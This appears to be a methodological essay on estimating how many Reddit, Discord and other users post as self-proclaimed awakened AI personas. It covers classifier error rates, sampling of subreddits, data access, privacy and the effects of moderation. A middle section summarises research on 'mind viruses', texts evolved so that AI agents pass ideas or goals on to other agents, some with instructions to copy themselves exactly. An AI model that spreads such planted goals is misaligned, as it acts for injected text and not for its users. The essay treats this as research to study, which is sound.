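At 97% specificity, false alarms alone would account for every flag. Below that, the estimate turns negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that a negative prevalence is meaningless. Sensitivity matters much less. With specificity still at 98%, the estimate would be 735 if sensitivity were 70% instead of 80%, and 568 if it were 90%.

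A researcher would therefore need to know the specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point, which requires labelling many accounts by hand. If the classifier wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 accounts known not to be cases, the specificity could plausibly be from about 97.1% to 98.9%. The corrected total could then be from under 100 accounts to about 1,200. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a different problem, in which the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1. For this classifier the sum is well above 1, but the estimate is still poor because true cases are so rare.

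Specificity must also be measured on accounts representative of those being counted. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the correction goes wrong if errors are concentrated in certain kinds of content and the test set contains too much or too little of it. To avoid this, it draws the test items by the same random procedure as the main sample and gives them the same weights. A classifier that correctly clears 99% of innocent accounts in a programming forum may clear far fewer in an occult forum, where innocent people use the same symbols and vocabulary as those who spread personas. Testing it only on programmers would make the total for both forums too high.

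For a population of this size, it is better for people to read all 1,500 flagged accounts. This would take 250 hours at ten minutes each and would remove most of the false flags, leaving missed cases as the main unknown. In this example, the classifier missed 128 cases among the 48,500 accounts it didn't flag, or about one in 380. A random sample of 5,000 of those accounts would contain about 13 missed cases, enough to show that the total is in the low hundreds at most. Reading that sample would take far longer than reading the flagged accounts, so a second classifier with a looser cut-off could screen it first.

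### Whether shared vocabulary shows that personas spread

Different cases may share language because chatbots produce it on their own, so the shared language doesn't by itself show that users caught the personas from one another. The experiments in Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues' *Mind Viruses* (2026) are the best evidence so far that chatbots do this.

The paper studies "mind viruses", which are ideas or goals that lead an AI agent to pass them on to other agents. An agent is a language model that can act on its own by sending messages and editing files. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them started out infected. In another, agents met in pairs and lost their chat history after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in the files they had written. The researchers had the model Kimi K2.5 write the infectious texts, test which ones spread, and rewrite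 the most successful over several rounds.

The subjects of these texts ranged from the welfare of whales to the dominance of a particular country, but the same themes kept appearing, including resonance and echoes, consciousness and persistence, and agents as "nodes" in a network. The themes were present before any selection, which suggests that they did not accumulate over the rounds of selection by helping texts to spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues had Kimi write ten new texts for each mind virus and compared them with the ones that had survived selection. Resonance language appeared in 29% of the new texts and 22% of the survivors, the language of nodes in 86% and 79%, and consciousness and persistence in 96% and 99%.

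The researchers then removed wording from Kimi's instructions that might have suggested the themes, such as a file name containing the word "soul". The theme of consciousness and persistence fell to 53%, so the instructions had contributed a good deal to it. Resonance stayed at 23% and nodes at 85%. Most other models they tried wrote the same way, with Llama 3.3 the notable exception. It seems that language models tend to write in this style when asked for a text that will spread from mind to mind.

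In the Reddit communities, similar vocabulary is therefore especially weak evidence of contact when it appears in seeds. Two users who separately ask their chatbots for something that will awaken other AIs may both receive a text about resonance, though neither has seen the other's. The themes may also help the texts spread. When Papadopoulos and colleagues had a model remove the themes, the texts spread less well on average, particularly the harmful ones, but other texts written without the themes spread well. These results concern spread between AI agents, and the paper didn't test whether the same language makes a human more likely to pass a text on.

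*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) provides a second example of convergence without contact between users. In one condition, Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revised itself in pursuit of happiness. It went through a series of named personas, including "Resonance" and "Weaver", each criticising the one before, and similar personas returned every four or five steps. When the goal was freedom, Gemini produced elaborate frameworks and no personas, so the outcome depends on the task.

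Both experiments used recent models, whose training data may include posts from the spiral communities. If so, the language could have travelled from one group of users to another through a model, which is a kind of spread even though the users never met. A commenter under *The Rise of Parasitic AI* pointed to earlier evidence, a list posted in March 2024 of themes that they and their friends had repeatedly met in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. The list includes recursion, strange loops, weaving and the void. It appeared nine months before Lopez's earliest cases, so the spiral communities can't have been the source.

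Better evidence of spread would come from details that a model is unlikely to produce on its own. If two accounts post the same 60-word passage with the same misspelling, one almost certainly copied the other, or both copied a third. But copying doesn't always leave matching text, because ideas can change beyond recognition as they spread. In the chains of agents that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, each agent tended to retell the idea in its own words. Some ideas lost their original content but spread just as well, and those that stayed intact often contained instructions to copy the text exactly. A search for matching text will therefore find users who pasted a seed but miss those who described their persona to a friend.

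Reply links can show who was in contact with whom. *Autoreflection* (2026) traces an Islamic term, *ikhlas*, through Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In its data, the term first appears in a comment by one agent, and the first full post to use it is by another. The second agent had replied directly to the first only eight times. A researcher could similarly check whether a Reddit user had replied to persona accounts before posting about a persona of their own. A reply would show contact, but not that the contact led to the post. A lack of replies would not show that the user hadn't seen those accounts' posts, since most people read forums without commenting.

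Contact with the forum can also lead to a user's persona without supplying its vocabulary. Another commenter under Lopez's essay compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. On this view, a model already has the potential to produce a Spiral persona, vocabulary included, and a seed from the forum merely sets it off.

The word "ache" might help to separate the explanations. Lopez found that personas widely used it for their lack of continuity between chats, and wanted to know whether they had arrived at it separately or picked it up from one another. The commenter who had collected themes from older models had never seen it used that way, so the usage may be characteristic of GPT-4o, or it may have begun with one persona and spread. A researcher could test this by holding a few hundred long conversations with GPT-4o without any seed and counting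 how often the word appears in that sense. If it appeared about as often as in the Reddit posts, copying would not be needed to explain its use there. ChatGPT users can no longer run that test because OpenAI has retired the model, but anyone who kept complete transcripts from early 2025 could still check when the word first appeared and what the user had pasted in before it.

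## Finding the communities and collecting their posts

Besides a rule for recognising cases, the count needs a way to choose which communities to search. Lopez's survey had no sampling frame that others could check. Building one requires a written procedure that someone else could follow to reach much the same list of communities. Two studies of AI companionship on Reddit describe their procedures in enough detail to copy.

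### Building a list of subreddits

In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026) searched Reddit for forums about romance with AI, using seven groups of terms: product names, general companion terms, relationship words, partner identities such as "aigirlfriend", virtual or digital partners, anime and role-play terms, and adult terms. Subreddit names can't contain spaces, so many of the terms appear in two forms, such as "airomance" and "ai_romance". They used a program to collect each forum's description and a few highly upvoted posts, and an automated check to classify whether the forum was mainly about romantic or sexual relationships with AI. They set the terms and criteria in advance and kept them constant. The search produced 72 subreddits, 12 of which had at most one post. The other 60 contained 1,383,641 posts by 391,191 users.

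Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, searched more widely for posts about teenagers' reliance on chatbots. They added search terms for the names of general chatbots and AI companies, and for problems such as "aiaddiction". They then checked whether each forum had substantial discussion of generative AI that was relevant to studying human–AI interaction. They worded this criterion independently of the search terms, so that a forum couldn't pass just by having "chatgpt" in its name.

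The 260 selected subreddits still include some that seem irrelevant, such as r/OpenAirsoft, whose name merely begins with the letters of "OpenAI", and r/geminis, which sounds like a forum for people born under that star sign. The final dataset includes 32 posts from r/geminis. A search for personas should include too many forums rather than too few, because leaving out a relevant forum misses all the cases in it, while including an irrelevant one only adds reading time, provided that a person checks every account before counting it.

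Namvarpour and colleagues found usable quotations in only 59 of the 260 subreddits, and 20 of those supplied a single post each. r/CharacterAI supplied 2,254 of the 3,930 posts, or 57%, and the four largest sources supplied 84%. The romance study also drew most of its posts from a few subreddits, with r/replika and r/CharacterAI accounting for 83%.

Persona users are probably spread out differently from the users in these figures, so a persona count can't safely skip the small forums. People who use Replika or Character.AI can meet in one large forum, but many dyads post in tiny subreddits of their own. Skipping two hundred subreddits with one case each would leave two hundred cases out of the count.

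A search for persona forums could start from Lopez's directory and add terms like these:

| Kind of term | Examples | What else it would find |
|---|---|---|
| Awakening | aisentience, aiconsciousness, sentientai | Philosophy and AI news |
| Imagery | spiral, recursion, lattice | Mathematics, programming, art |
| Partnership | humanai, aicompanion, aidyad | Ordinary AI companionship |
| Rights | airights, aiwelfare | Policy debates |
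| Products | chatgpt, gpt4o, claude | General AI forums |

The check that follows should use the case definition instead of the imagery. A forum could pass if its accounts post text as the words of a named AI character that claims to be awake or conscious, so that forums whose personas write plainly are included. The check should use recent posts rather than the most upvoted ones, because posts in these forums get almost no upvotes.

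### Following accounts from forum to forum

A keyword search will miss a subreddit named after its founder's persona. The researcher can find it through the accounts that post there, because users typically post the same introduction in several forums. After grading the first cases, the researcher lists every other subreddit where those accounts have posted on behalf of a persona, reads the new ones for further cases, and repeats the process. Cross-posts, which republish a post in a second subreddit with a link to the original, give the same information more directly. Reddit doesn't publish subreddit member lists, so the researcher has to use shared posters as a proxy for shared members.

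The search needs a stopping rule, chosen beforehand. One such rule is to stop when a round adds less than 2% of the total found so far. If successive rounds find 150, 60, 18 and 4 new cases, the search ends after the fourth, which added 4 of 232. But meeting the rule only shows that the search has run out of links to follow. If a group of Italian users never posts in the English-language forums, a search that starts in English could meet the rule without finding any of them. Starting from several unconnected places makes this less likely, and the published frame should state which languages it covers. Chang and colleagues, for example, dropped posts in which more than a quarter of the words weren't English.

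Some persona accounts never post in a persona forum. In the study of teenagers, 545 posts came from r/ChatGPT, a general forum for ChatGPT users. Only r/CharacterAI supplied more. r/ChatGPT is too large to read in full, but a random sample of its accounts would show roughly how many cases the list of persona forums misses.

Suppose that 400,000 accounts posted in the large AI forums during the study period. The researcher screens a random 20,000 of them and finds six cases that weren't already on the list. Scaling up to all 400,000 accounts gives an estimate of 120 such cases. Because this estimate is based on only six cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 261. This range is wide, but the researcher couldn't estimate the number without the sample.

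The frame should start well before Lopez's earliest cases, perhaps in January 2024, to include a quiet period for comparison. Researchers should also log when and how they found each community, and whether it was open, private or banned at the time. If the keyword search and the links between accounts produce separate lists, their overlap can later help estimate how many cases both missed.

A fixed list also lets researchers collect posts from the same subreddits again later. AusReddit, a databank at Queensland University of Technology, holds posts and comments from subreddits that its curators consider Australian. According to Fleet's *Exploring AusReddit*, the 2026 update covers 593 subreddits, with 6.7 million posts and more than 131 million comments. A persona databank would be far smaller, but it would need more frequent additions because its communities appear and disappear quickly.

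### Posts collected and membership figures

Membership figures make a sample look larger than it is. *My Boyfriend is AI* analysed 1,506 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which had over 27,000 members. Even if every post had a different author, those authors would equal less than 6% of the membership. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) covers 2,428 posts from two communities with over 26,500 members between them, so the people who wrote those posts could equal at most about 9% of the membership.

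Neither study claims to count people with AI partners or people harmed by chatbots. But a journalist writing a headline is likely to use the membership figure, which includes people who joined out of curiosity and never posted.

The 1,506 posts were also only the highest-ranked ones from December 2024 to August 2025, because the limits of Reddit's official interface prevented the team from collecting the rest. The team argues that these posts capture what the community engaged with most, which suits a study of what members talk about. But a count of the users who spread personas would miss most of them if it selected posts this way, because hardly anyone upvotes their posts.

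Chang and colleagues had the full post histories, but their result depended heavily on how strictly they filtered them. In the final filter, they kept a post only if a first-person phrase such as "I talk to" appeared within 80 characters of a specific companion term. They kept 3,383 posts and set aside another 10,540 with weaker signs of a relationship. Including the weaker group would have made the dataset about four times as large. Keeping only the clearest posts made sense for a study of themes, but researchers producing a count should publish both totals.

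Their table of subreddits also shows why forum totals shouldn't be added together. The author counts for its 24 subreddits add up to 2,898, but the percentages beside them imply only about 2,817 different accounts, because some people posted in more than one forum. The difference is 3% here, but it could be much larger among persona users because they repeat their introductions.

### Getting the posts from Reddit

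Reddit is closing the route that most researchers have used, its public API, which lets a program request data from the site. The API has also supplied moderation tools and archives. According to Data365's *Reddit API Rate Limits in 2026*, new requests for access had to arrive by 31 October 2026. Reddit also set 13 November as the end date for its RSS feeds, which let anyone follow a subreddit's new posts without an account. *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as telling the feeds' users, "There is no replacement".

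Projects that already have access will lose it soon. On 12 January 2027, Reddit will begin cutting off programs that haven't registered or contacted the company, and in March it will end the remaining public access, according to a Reddit administrator quoted in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026). Registered programs are supposed to move to Devvit, Reddit's own platform for developers. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 14,000 had registered by early October. Reddit's existing agreements with companies that pay for its data will continue, as the headline of MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) indicates.

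A project that still has access is more likely to be limited by how far back it can read than by how fast it can collect posts. Data365 gives the limit for free access as 100 requests a minute, averaged over ten minutes. One request can return up to 100 posts, so at full speed a program could take less than two and a half hours to collect as many posts as Chang and colleagues used. But Reddit's listings stop after about 1,000 items, which is more than enough for a subreddit with one dyad in it and too few for r/ChatGPT.

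The same limit of 1,000 applies to an account's history, and a dyad that posts 30 comments a day reaches it in about five weeks. After that, the listing no longer shows the comments from before the persona appeared, or the first ones written on its behalf. The early comments of the most active accounts are therefore the hardest to recover through the API.

The API no longer returns the text of a post that its author has deleted. If someone deletes their account, their posts stay up without the author's name, according to the clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Reddit Privacy Policy*. A researcher can still count those posts but can't tell how many accounts wrote them.

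### The researcher programme

Reddit is building a replacement service for academics, Reddit for Researchers, with OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes a service that lets academics analyse Reddit data for non-commercial research while protecting users' privacy. Snurb (2025), in *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*, summarises an October 2025 conference talk in which Ari Stillman said that the promised programme had failed to materialise. However, OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* reports that it has expanded to dozens of researchers, some of whom study the detection of AI-generated content. That is still too few places for the many academics who have relied on the API.

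Under Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy*, researchers must keep only the data their immediate project needs and rerun their queries on the latest data export, so that their findings reflect removals and deletions. A persona count updated this way could shrink each time, even if no user has stopped posting, so the published total should include the date of the export. Researchers applying for access should also ask whether the export includes very small subreddits and complete account histories, since a count needs both.

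### Pushshift and its successors

For years, most researchers avoided these problems by using Pushshift, an independent archive that copied Reddit's posts and comments and offered its own search. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) describes it as five years old, with a community of several hundred users. Pushshift is no longer open to researchers. Its *NCRI Reddit Access* requires users to certify that they moderate a subreddit and will use the data only for moderation, so even researchers who are moderators can't use the data for research.

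The main successor is Arctic Shift. It holds posts and comments from 2005 onward, according to Context7's *Arctic Shift*, and Archivarix's *Arctic Shift* says it is updated regularly. Users can download the data in bulk or search it online, but a text search covers only one subreddit or one account at a time. Such a search works well for reading the history of a suspected case. To search all of Reddit for a phrase, a researcher has to download the bulk files and search them locally. Both companionship studies took their posts from Arctic Shift.

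PullPush, another successor, can search every subreddit at once, but when it came back online in October 2025, its data ended on 20 May. If that gap remains, a search would find posts from the spring wave of personas but miss those from the summer, when many users were founding projects and subreddits.

An archive copies posts as they appear, so it often keeps text that the author or a moderator later removed. If a post is removed before it is copied, the archive misses the text and may record only that the post existed. Reddit reports that automated systems carried out 68.6% of moderators' removals in the second half of 2025, and such systems can act within seconds.

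The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages, is no longer much help with recent Reddit posts. *Reddit will block the Internet Archive* (Willison, 2025) cites a report from The Verge that Reddit would stop the Wayback Machine from saving posts, comments and profiles, and allow it to save only the homepage. Copies saved before August 2025 may still show what a now-vanished persona forum looked like that spring.

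The sources compare as follows in December 2026:

| Source | Period | Deleted text | Account history | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Latest 1,000 or so items in each listing | No | Latest 1,000 or so items | Closed to new requests; ends March 2027 |
| Reddit for Researchers | Set by the data export | Lost when the export is refreshed | Set by the data export | By application |
| Pushshift | Historical archive | Often kept | Yes | Moderators only |
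| Arctic Shift | 2005 to the present | Often kept | Yes | Open |
| PullPush | To 20 May 2025, when last reported | Often kept | Yes | Open |

For the wave of 2025, Arctic Shift is the best source because it combines long account histories with some of the deleted text. But it gets its data through Reddit's official API, so it may be unable to add new posts after March 2027. A researcher following the communities beyond that date should apply to Reddit now, and save the list of subreddits while outsiders can still check it.

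### Counting on Discord

Researchers can count much less on Discord without joining a server. Anyone who opens an invitation link can see the server's name, how many members it has and how many are online. The link also leads to the server's numeric ID, which encodes when it was created. A researcher could collect every Discord link posted in the persona subreddits, use the IDs to find when each server opened, and record both counts weekly to see whether it is growing. Many invitations expire, so links posted in 2025 may no longer work.

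A server's member total includes every account that has joined and not left. Some are bots that greet newcomers or remove spam, and others belong to people who have never posted. A server with 400 members might have 30 who post, five of them on behalf of a persona. Totals for different servers can't be added together, because the same person can join all of them.

A researcher who joins a server can see more of it, but not everything. Server owners can restrict any channel to certain roles, and many servers show newcomers only the rules until a moderator approves them. A community might have a public channel for general talk about AI and a closed one where dyads post. A researcher who could read only the public channel might record no cases.

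Published datasets don't fill the gap. *Discord Unveiled* used Discord's API to collect about 2.05 billion messages by 4.74 million users, and anonymised them. The messages came from 3,167 servers, roughly a tenth of those in the Discovery directory. The collection stops at the end of 2024, just as Lopez's earliest cases begin. A newer version collected the same way would still miss small private servers.

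Discord's rules also forbid scraping and automating ordinary user accounts, and only someone with permission to manage a server can add a bot to it. The best approach would be to ask the server's owner to add a bot that counts how many different accounts post in each channel without storing what they write. Owners who refuse probably differ from those who agree, so the results would describe the more open servers. Without permission, the researcher should report only the number of members, labeled as such, and leave the number of cases blank.

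### X, Substack, LinkedIn and GitHub

Each of the other sites adds a little. On X, replies and reposts show who passed a text to whom, but the company charges for access to its API. Substack has long, dated essays by people who might never post on Reddit. Its subscriber numbers count readers, most of whom may have no persona of their own. LinkedIn could reveal professionals who present a persona as a business or research partner. People there usually post under their real names, alongside their employers' names, so exposure could harm them more than it would on Reddit.

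GitHub may be the most useful of the four for establishing dates. It keeps earlier versions of a file, so a researcher can see when a user changed a spore stored there. It also shows when someone has made a linked copy of a project, called a fork. The dates on individual changes are less reliable, because whoever makes a change can set its date to any value.

### What a researcher may collect

Reddit requires researchers to get explicit approval before accessing any data through its API. It also forbids them from inferring sensitive characteristics from the data, such as health, political affiliation or sexual orientation. A study that labelled accounts as psychotic would break this rule, and one that labelled them as followers of a new religion might. Counting accounts by what they post is much easier to defend.

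The policy also bans attempts to re-identify users, including by matching their data with identifiers from other sites. This makes it difficult to tell whether a Reddit account and a Discord account belong to the same person, even when they share an unusual name. Any estimate that depends on overlap between sites would need Reddit's permission or the users' consent. Without either, the researcher can compare only lists drawn from Reddit.

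Reddit's rules conflict most with an accurate count when posts have been deleted. Reddit says that apps must not keep or display local copies of content that users have deleted, and that collecting data without explicit permission violates its terms. But persona posts disappear so often that leaving out the missing ones would make the count too low. Pushshift faced the same conflict. Reagle writes in *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* that it struggled to keep up with users' deletion requests, and that this was one of the stated reasons it lost access to Reddit's API.

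Users themselves may be less concerned than Reddit. In interviews for *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023), most people weren't very worried about their deleted posts surviving in archives and datasets, as long as nobody could easily connect them to the rest of their activity or their identity. But counting accounts means connecting each person's posts, which would have worried them. A reasonable compromise is to grade the account, keep the grade and the dates, and erase the text of deleted posts. Researchers would need to settle with Reddit and the university's lawyers whether this is acceptable to Reddit before collection starts.

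Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had scraped its content without permission. That October it sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms, alleging that they had bypassed its protections by collecting Reddit posts from Google's search results. These suits concern commercial use and are a poor guide to how a court would treat a university study. But the case against Anthropic relies partly on Reddit's user agreement, which also applies to academics.

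### Ethics review

An ethics committee may not ask to review a study of public posts. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) state in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* that their analysis of Reddit discussions needed no review board approval because the data were public. They still removed identifying details and paraphrased the quotations, and they cite research on chatrooms in which participants often objected to being studied without consent. A persona study should go to a committee even where the rules don't require it, because some of the people it counts may be unwell, and a stranger who finds one of them through the published paper could harm them.

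Researchers should also avoid influencing the communities they are counting. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview, a debating forum, without telling its members. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the forum's moderators complained, and that the university defended the project as valuable and called its risks minimal. A researcher could probably get into a closed Discord server with an invented persona, but this would deceive people who may already have trouble telling what is real, and it would add a false case to the population being counted.

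### Protecting the people counted

The data files should store a hash of each username instead of the username itself. A hash function always turns the same name into the same random-looking string, so the researcher can follow an account from one subreddit to another without storing its name. An ordinary hash gives little protection because Reddit usernames are public, and anyone could hash a list of them and look for matches. A laptop could hash the names of all 391,191 users in *Technically Love* in seconds. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this. The researcher should keep the key apart from the data and destroy it once collection is over.

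Persona names need the same treatment. Many are so unusual that searching for one would lead to the user, as would searching for a signature made of a particular row of symbols. Naming a small subreddit can also identify people, such as a founder who is the only one posting there. Forums with fewer than, say, ten cases should appear only in a combined total.

Researchers should paraphrase quotations in full, then search online for each paraphrase to check that the original doesn't come up. Zhu and colleagues summarised their example posts in a table to protect the posters' privacy, but the table also prints short phrases from those posts, and a distinctive phrase may be enough to find the original through a search engine. Exact wording is still useful during the analysis. Namvarpour and colleagues had a language model pick out quotations and rejected any that didn't match the original post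 exactly. Researchers studying personas can run the same check in their private files.

Seeds are also risky because anyone who reads one can use it. A paper can summarize a seed's instructions to the chatbot and report how often the seed appears without printing the text. The originals belong in encrypted storage, and other researchers can apply for access to compare them.

Publishing post identifiers like those in Aghakhani and Rezapour's dataset would reveal too much about persona accounts. An identifier leads directly to the post and its username, and an archive may still have both after the user has deleted them. It would be safer to publish the search terms, the coding rules, and monthly totals for each grade, and to share the identifiers only with researchers who agree in writing not to contact or name anyone.

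## How bans, deletions and moves distort the counts

A search today for persona posts from April 2025 would find fewer of them than the same search in May 2025. Since then, authors have deleted some posts, moderators have removed others, and some of the subreddits may have closed. Users who lost an account or a forum may have started again under another name. Missing posts make a count too low and new names make it too high, so a count repeated over time can show a rise or fall that never happened.

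### The trace each loss leaves

A researcher who returns to a post, account or subreddit can often tell what happened to it:

| What happened | What a later visit shows |
|---|---|
| The author deleted the post | "[deleted]" in place of the text |
| The author deleted the account | The posts, with "[deleted]" in place of the username |
| A moderator removed the post | "[removed]" in place of the text |
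| A moderator banned the user from one subreddit | No notice, only an end to the user's posts there |
| Reddit suspended the account | A suspension notice on the profile |
| Reddit banned the subreddit | A ban notice and none of the posts |
| Moderators made the subreddit private | A privacy notice and none of the posts |
| The founder lost interest | The old posts and no new ones |

*The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) describes the separate labels for deleted and removed text, and notes that it is unclear what happened to such posts in Reddit's early years. Persona posts are recent enough for the labels to apply. Deletions and removals need separate totals because they have different causes. If many users delete their persona posts in the same month, they may be giving up on their personas. A jump in removals more likely means moderators have changed a rule.

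A removed comment can't be traced to its author using only data collected after the removal. According to *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), when a moderator removes a comment, only its ID number stays public. Twelve removed comments could therefore have come from twelve users or from one.

When Reddit bans a subreddit, everything in it disappears at once. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) reports that Reddit removed all four subreddits that Tousseyn's company had built as a marketing experiment, with 240 posts and 1,485 subscribers, and restored nothing. But *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (Thomas, Riehm and colleagues, 2021) notes that when Reddit bans a subreddit, it doesn't usually ban its members. A persona user who posted only in a banned subreddit would still have an account, though it might look as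 if it had never posted.

A ban from a single subreddit is the hardest loss to detect, because nothing public distinguishes a banned user from one who got bored. A few subreddits, however, publish their moderators' actions through a bot. In the logs collected for *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, moderators banned users 902 times and lifted bans 141 times, so some banned users are allowed back.

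The date of a closure can also mislead. Reddit stopped most users from posting in r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, in February 2020, but didn't ban it until late June. Using the ban to date the end of the community would place it four months too late. A community can also seem inactive while its members are still posting. After Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for ridiculing overweight people, its users moved in large numbers to r/fatlogic, whose moderators made it private to keep them out. *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) therefore shows no activity in r/fatlogic. A dataset should record activity in a private subreddit as unknown, not zero.

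### Measuring the removal rate

To measure how many posts moderators remove, a researcher needs a copy of each post made soon after it appeared and another made later, linked by the post's ID number. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* saved comments as they appeared and looked each one up again after 24 hours. *Adjusting for Confounders with Text* (2020) compared copies made within seconds of posting with copies made about two months later. The removal rate is the number of posts marked "[removed]" in the later copies divided by the number of posts in the early copies.

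Suppose an archive has early copies of 2,000 persona posts. A later copy shows 1,300 of them intact, 400 removed by moderators, 200 deleted by their authors and 100 missing because Reddit banned their subreddit. The removal rate is 400 out of 2,000, or 20%, and the total loss is 35%.

The method fails when automated moderation removes posts before the archive copies them, because without the text nobody can tell which of those posts were about personas. If moderation removed another 500 persona posts this way, the true removal rate would be 900 out of 2,500, or 36%.

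Gaps in the archive cause a similar problem. *The anatomy of Reddit* cites an estimate that the main archive lacked only 0.043% of comments and 0.65% of posts from 2006 to early 2016, but gaps can fall in the period a study most needs. Thomas and colleagues could not collect data from the last seven weeks of r/MillionDollarExtreme before Reddit banned it. They left those weeks out of their charts because plotting them as zero would have suggested that the users had gone quiet before the ban.

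The time between the two copies also has to be the same for every post. If a researcher looks up everything in December 2026, posts from April 2025 have had twenty months to disappear, while those from November 2026 have had one. Persona posting could then appear to be growing when it was steady. Looking up each post 60 days after it appeared avoids this.

Even with equal intervals, a removal rate from one year may not apply to the next. Reddit's new Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a subreddit's rules, and can remove the post automatically if the moderators allow it. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reports tests in over 700 communities and a wider release later in the year. A language model might catch a plainly written persona that an older keyword filter would miss.

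Public moderator logs offer an independent check on counts of removed comments. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) counted comments marked "[removed]" in 50,690 subreddits and compared its figures with moderator logs from 187 subreddits, 143 of which were also in its sample. Public logs exist only where moderators have invited the bot that publishes them, and the bot shows only the latest three months. Anyone who wants the logs for persona subreddits has to ask the moderators and save the entries as they appear.

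A removal rate can correct a count of posts but not a count of accounts. If moderators remove 36% of persona posts, someone who posts once has a 36% chance of disappearing from the later copy. If the moderators decide independently, someone who posts the same introduction in three subreddits has less than a 5% chance of losing all three posts, and someone who posts it in twelve will almost certainly remain visible. Removals therefore mostly hide people who post once or twice.

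### How moderators have treated persona posts

Lopez, who gives the broadest account of how moderators respond, observed that general subreddits quickly shut down persona posts. She found it disconcerting how little this seemed to deter the users. She gives no removal rate, and she would have had trouble measuring one because she read the posts that were still up.

The best-documented bans are in r/accelerate, a subreddit for people who want AI to advance faster. By early June 2025, its moderators had announced that they were quietly banning users who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* quotes a moderator who said they had banned "over 100" people for this reason and had seen an increase that month. Latin Times (2025) gives the same number and adds that some of the users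 claimed to have developed "recursive AI" or learned spiritual truths from chatbots. Its article relies on 404 Media and the moderators' announcement, so it doesn't independently confirm the number.

The moderators of r/accelerate banned people for what they appeared to believe, not for posting on behalf of a persona. Some of the hundred may have had personas that met every criterion for a case, while others may have used a chatbot to write a theory of physics without ever naming the chatbot. The number is still large for one forum, since Lopez had recorded 115 cases across Reddit by that September. Nobody knows how many of the banned people were among those cases. No other subreddit's moderators seem to have published a comparable figure.

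The bans also make r/accelerate a poor place to look for cases afterwards. A researcher who visited it in July 2025 might have concluded that its members had little interest in personas, even though its moderators had just banned more than a hundred people who may have been too interested in them.

Stricter moderation can increase the number of communities with persona posts while reducing the number of visible posts. Suppose 60 dyads each post ten times a week in a general AI forum, and its moderators ban them all. Fifteen dyads give up. The other 45 spread out over 20 new subreddits, where they have fewer readers and each post six times a week. The number of communities with persona posts has risen from one to 20, and weekly posts have fallen from 600 to 270. A journalist counting subreddits would report rapid growth and one counting posts would report a fall of more than half, although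 the number of dyads has fallen by a quarter.

New subreddits may not last. After Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, users founded replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) found that Reddit banned them or their users abandoned them within weeks. New persona subreddits may survive longer, because Reddit had prohibited r/fatpeoplehate's behaviour across the whole site, whereas persona users are usually restricted by the rules of a single subreddit. But a list of every persona subreddit ever founded would keep growing even if most were empty.

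### What the r/ChatGPT study leaves out

Researchers often drop removed posts for good reasons, but this can hide most of the persona posts in a forum. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, tracked post topics in the largest ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. They excluded deleted or removed posts, posts by moderators, and posts that Reddit tells search engines to skip. To filter out spam, they also excluded posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments, using comment counts updated in January 2026. This left 137,154 posts by 89,346 users.

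These rules suit a study of what ordinary users talk about, but a persona's introduction is likely to fail at least one of them. Moderators may remove it, or it may get no replies. A message written entirely in symbols would probably also fail the length test.

Suppose users submit 100 persona posts to such a forum in a month. Moderators remove 40, and half of the other 60 get fewer than two comments, so 30 remain in the study. The next month, users submit another 100, but the moderators have become stricter and remove 70. Half of the other 30 get too few comments, leaving 15. Persona posting appears to have halved, although users submitted the same number of posts in both months.

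Excluding moderators' posts has little effect on counts in r/ChatGPT, a huge forum with few moderators, but it would remove nearly everything from a tiny persona subreddit run by its only regular poster. Researchers who apply filters from studies of large forums to personas should first check how many of their known cases would pass them.

### Where users went after earlier bans

Nobody has followed persona users after a ban, but several studies have followed users of other banned subreddits. Those subreddits promoted hatred, conspiracy theories or partisan politics, and their members may have reacted differently from people attached to a chatbot. The studies still show how much the measured effect of a ban depends on who counts as a member.

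Three of them cover r/fatpeoplehate, which Reddit banned in June 2015. Besides Thomas and colleagues and Chandrasekharan and colleagues, Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, examined where its users went:

| Study | Who counts as a member | Members | Share who stopped posting on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 10 or more posts in the year before the ban | 16,548 | About 4% to 10% for most of the eight bans studied |
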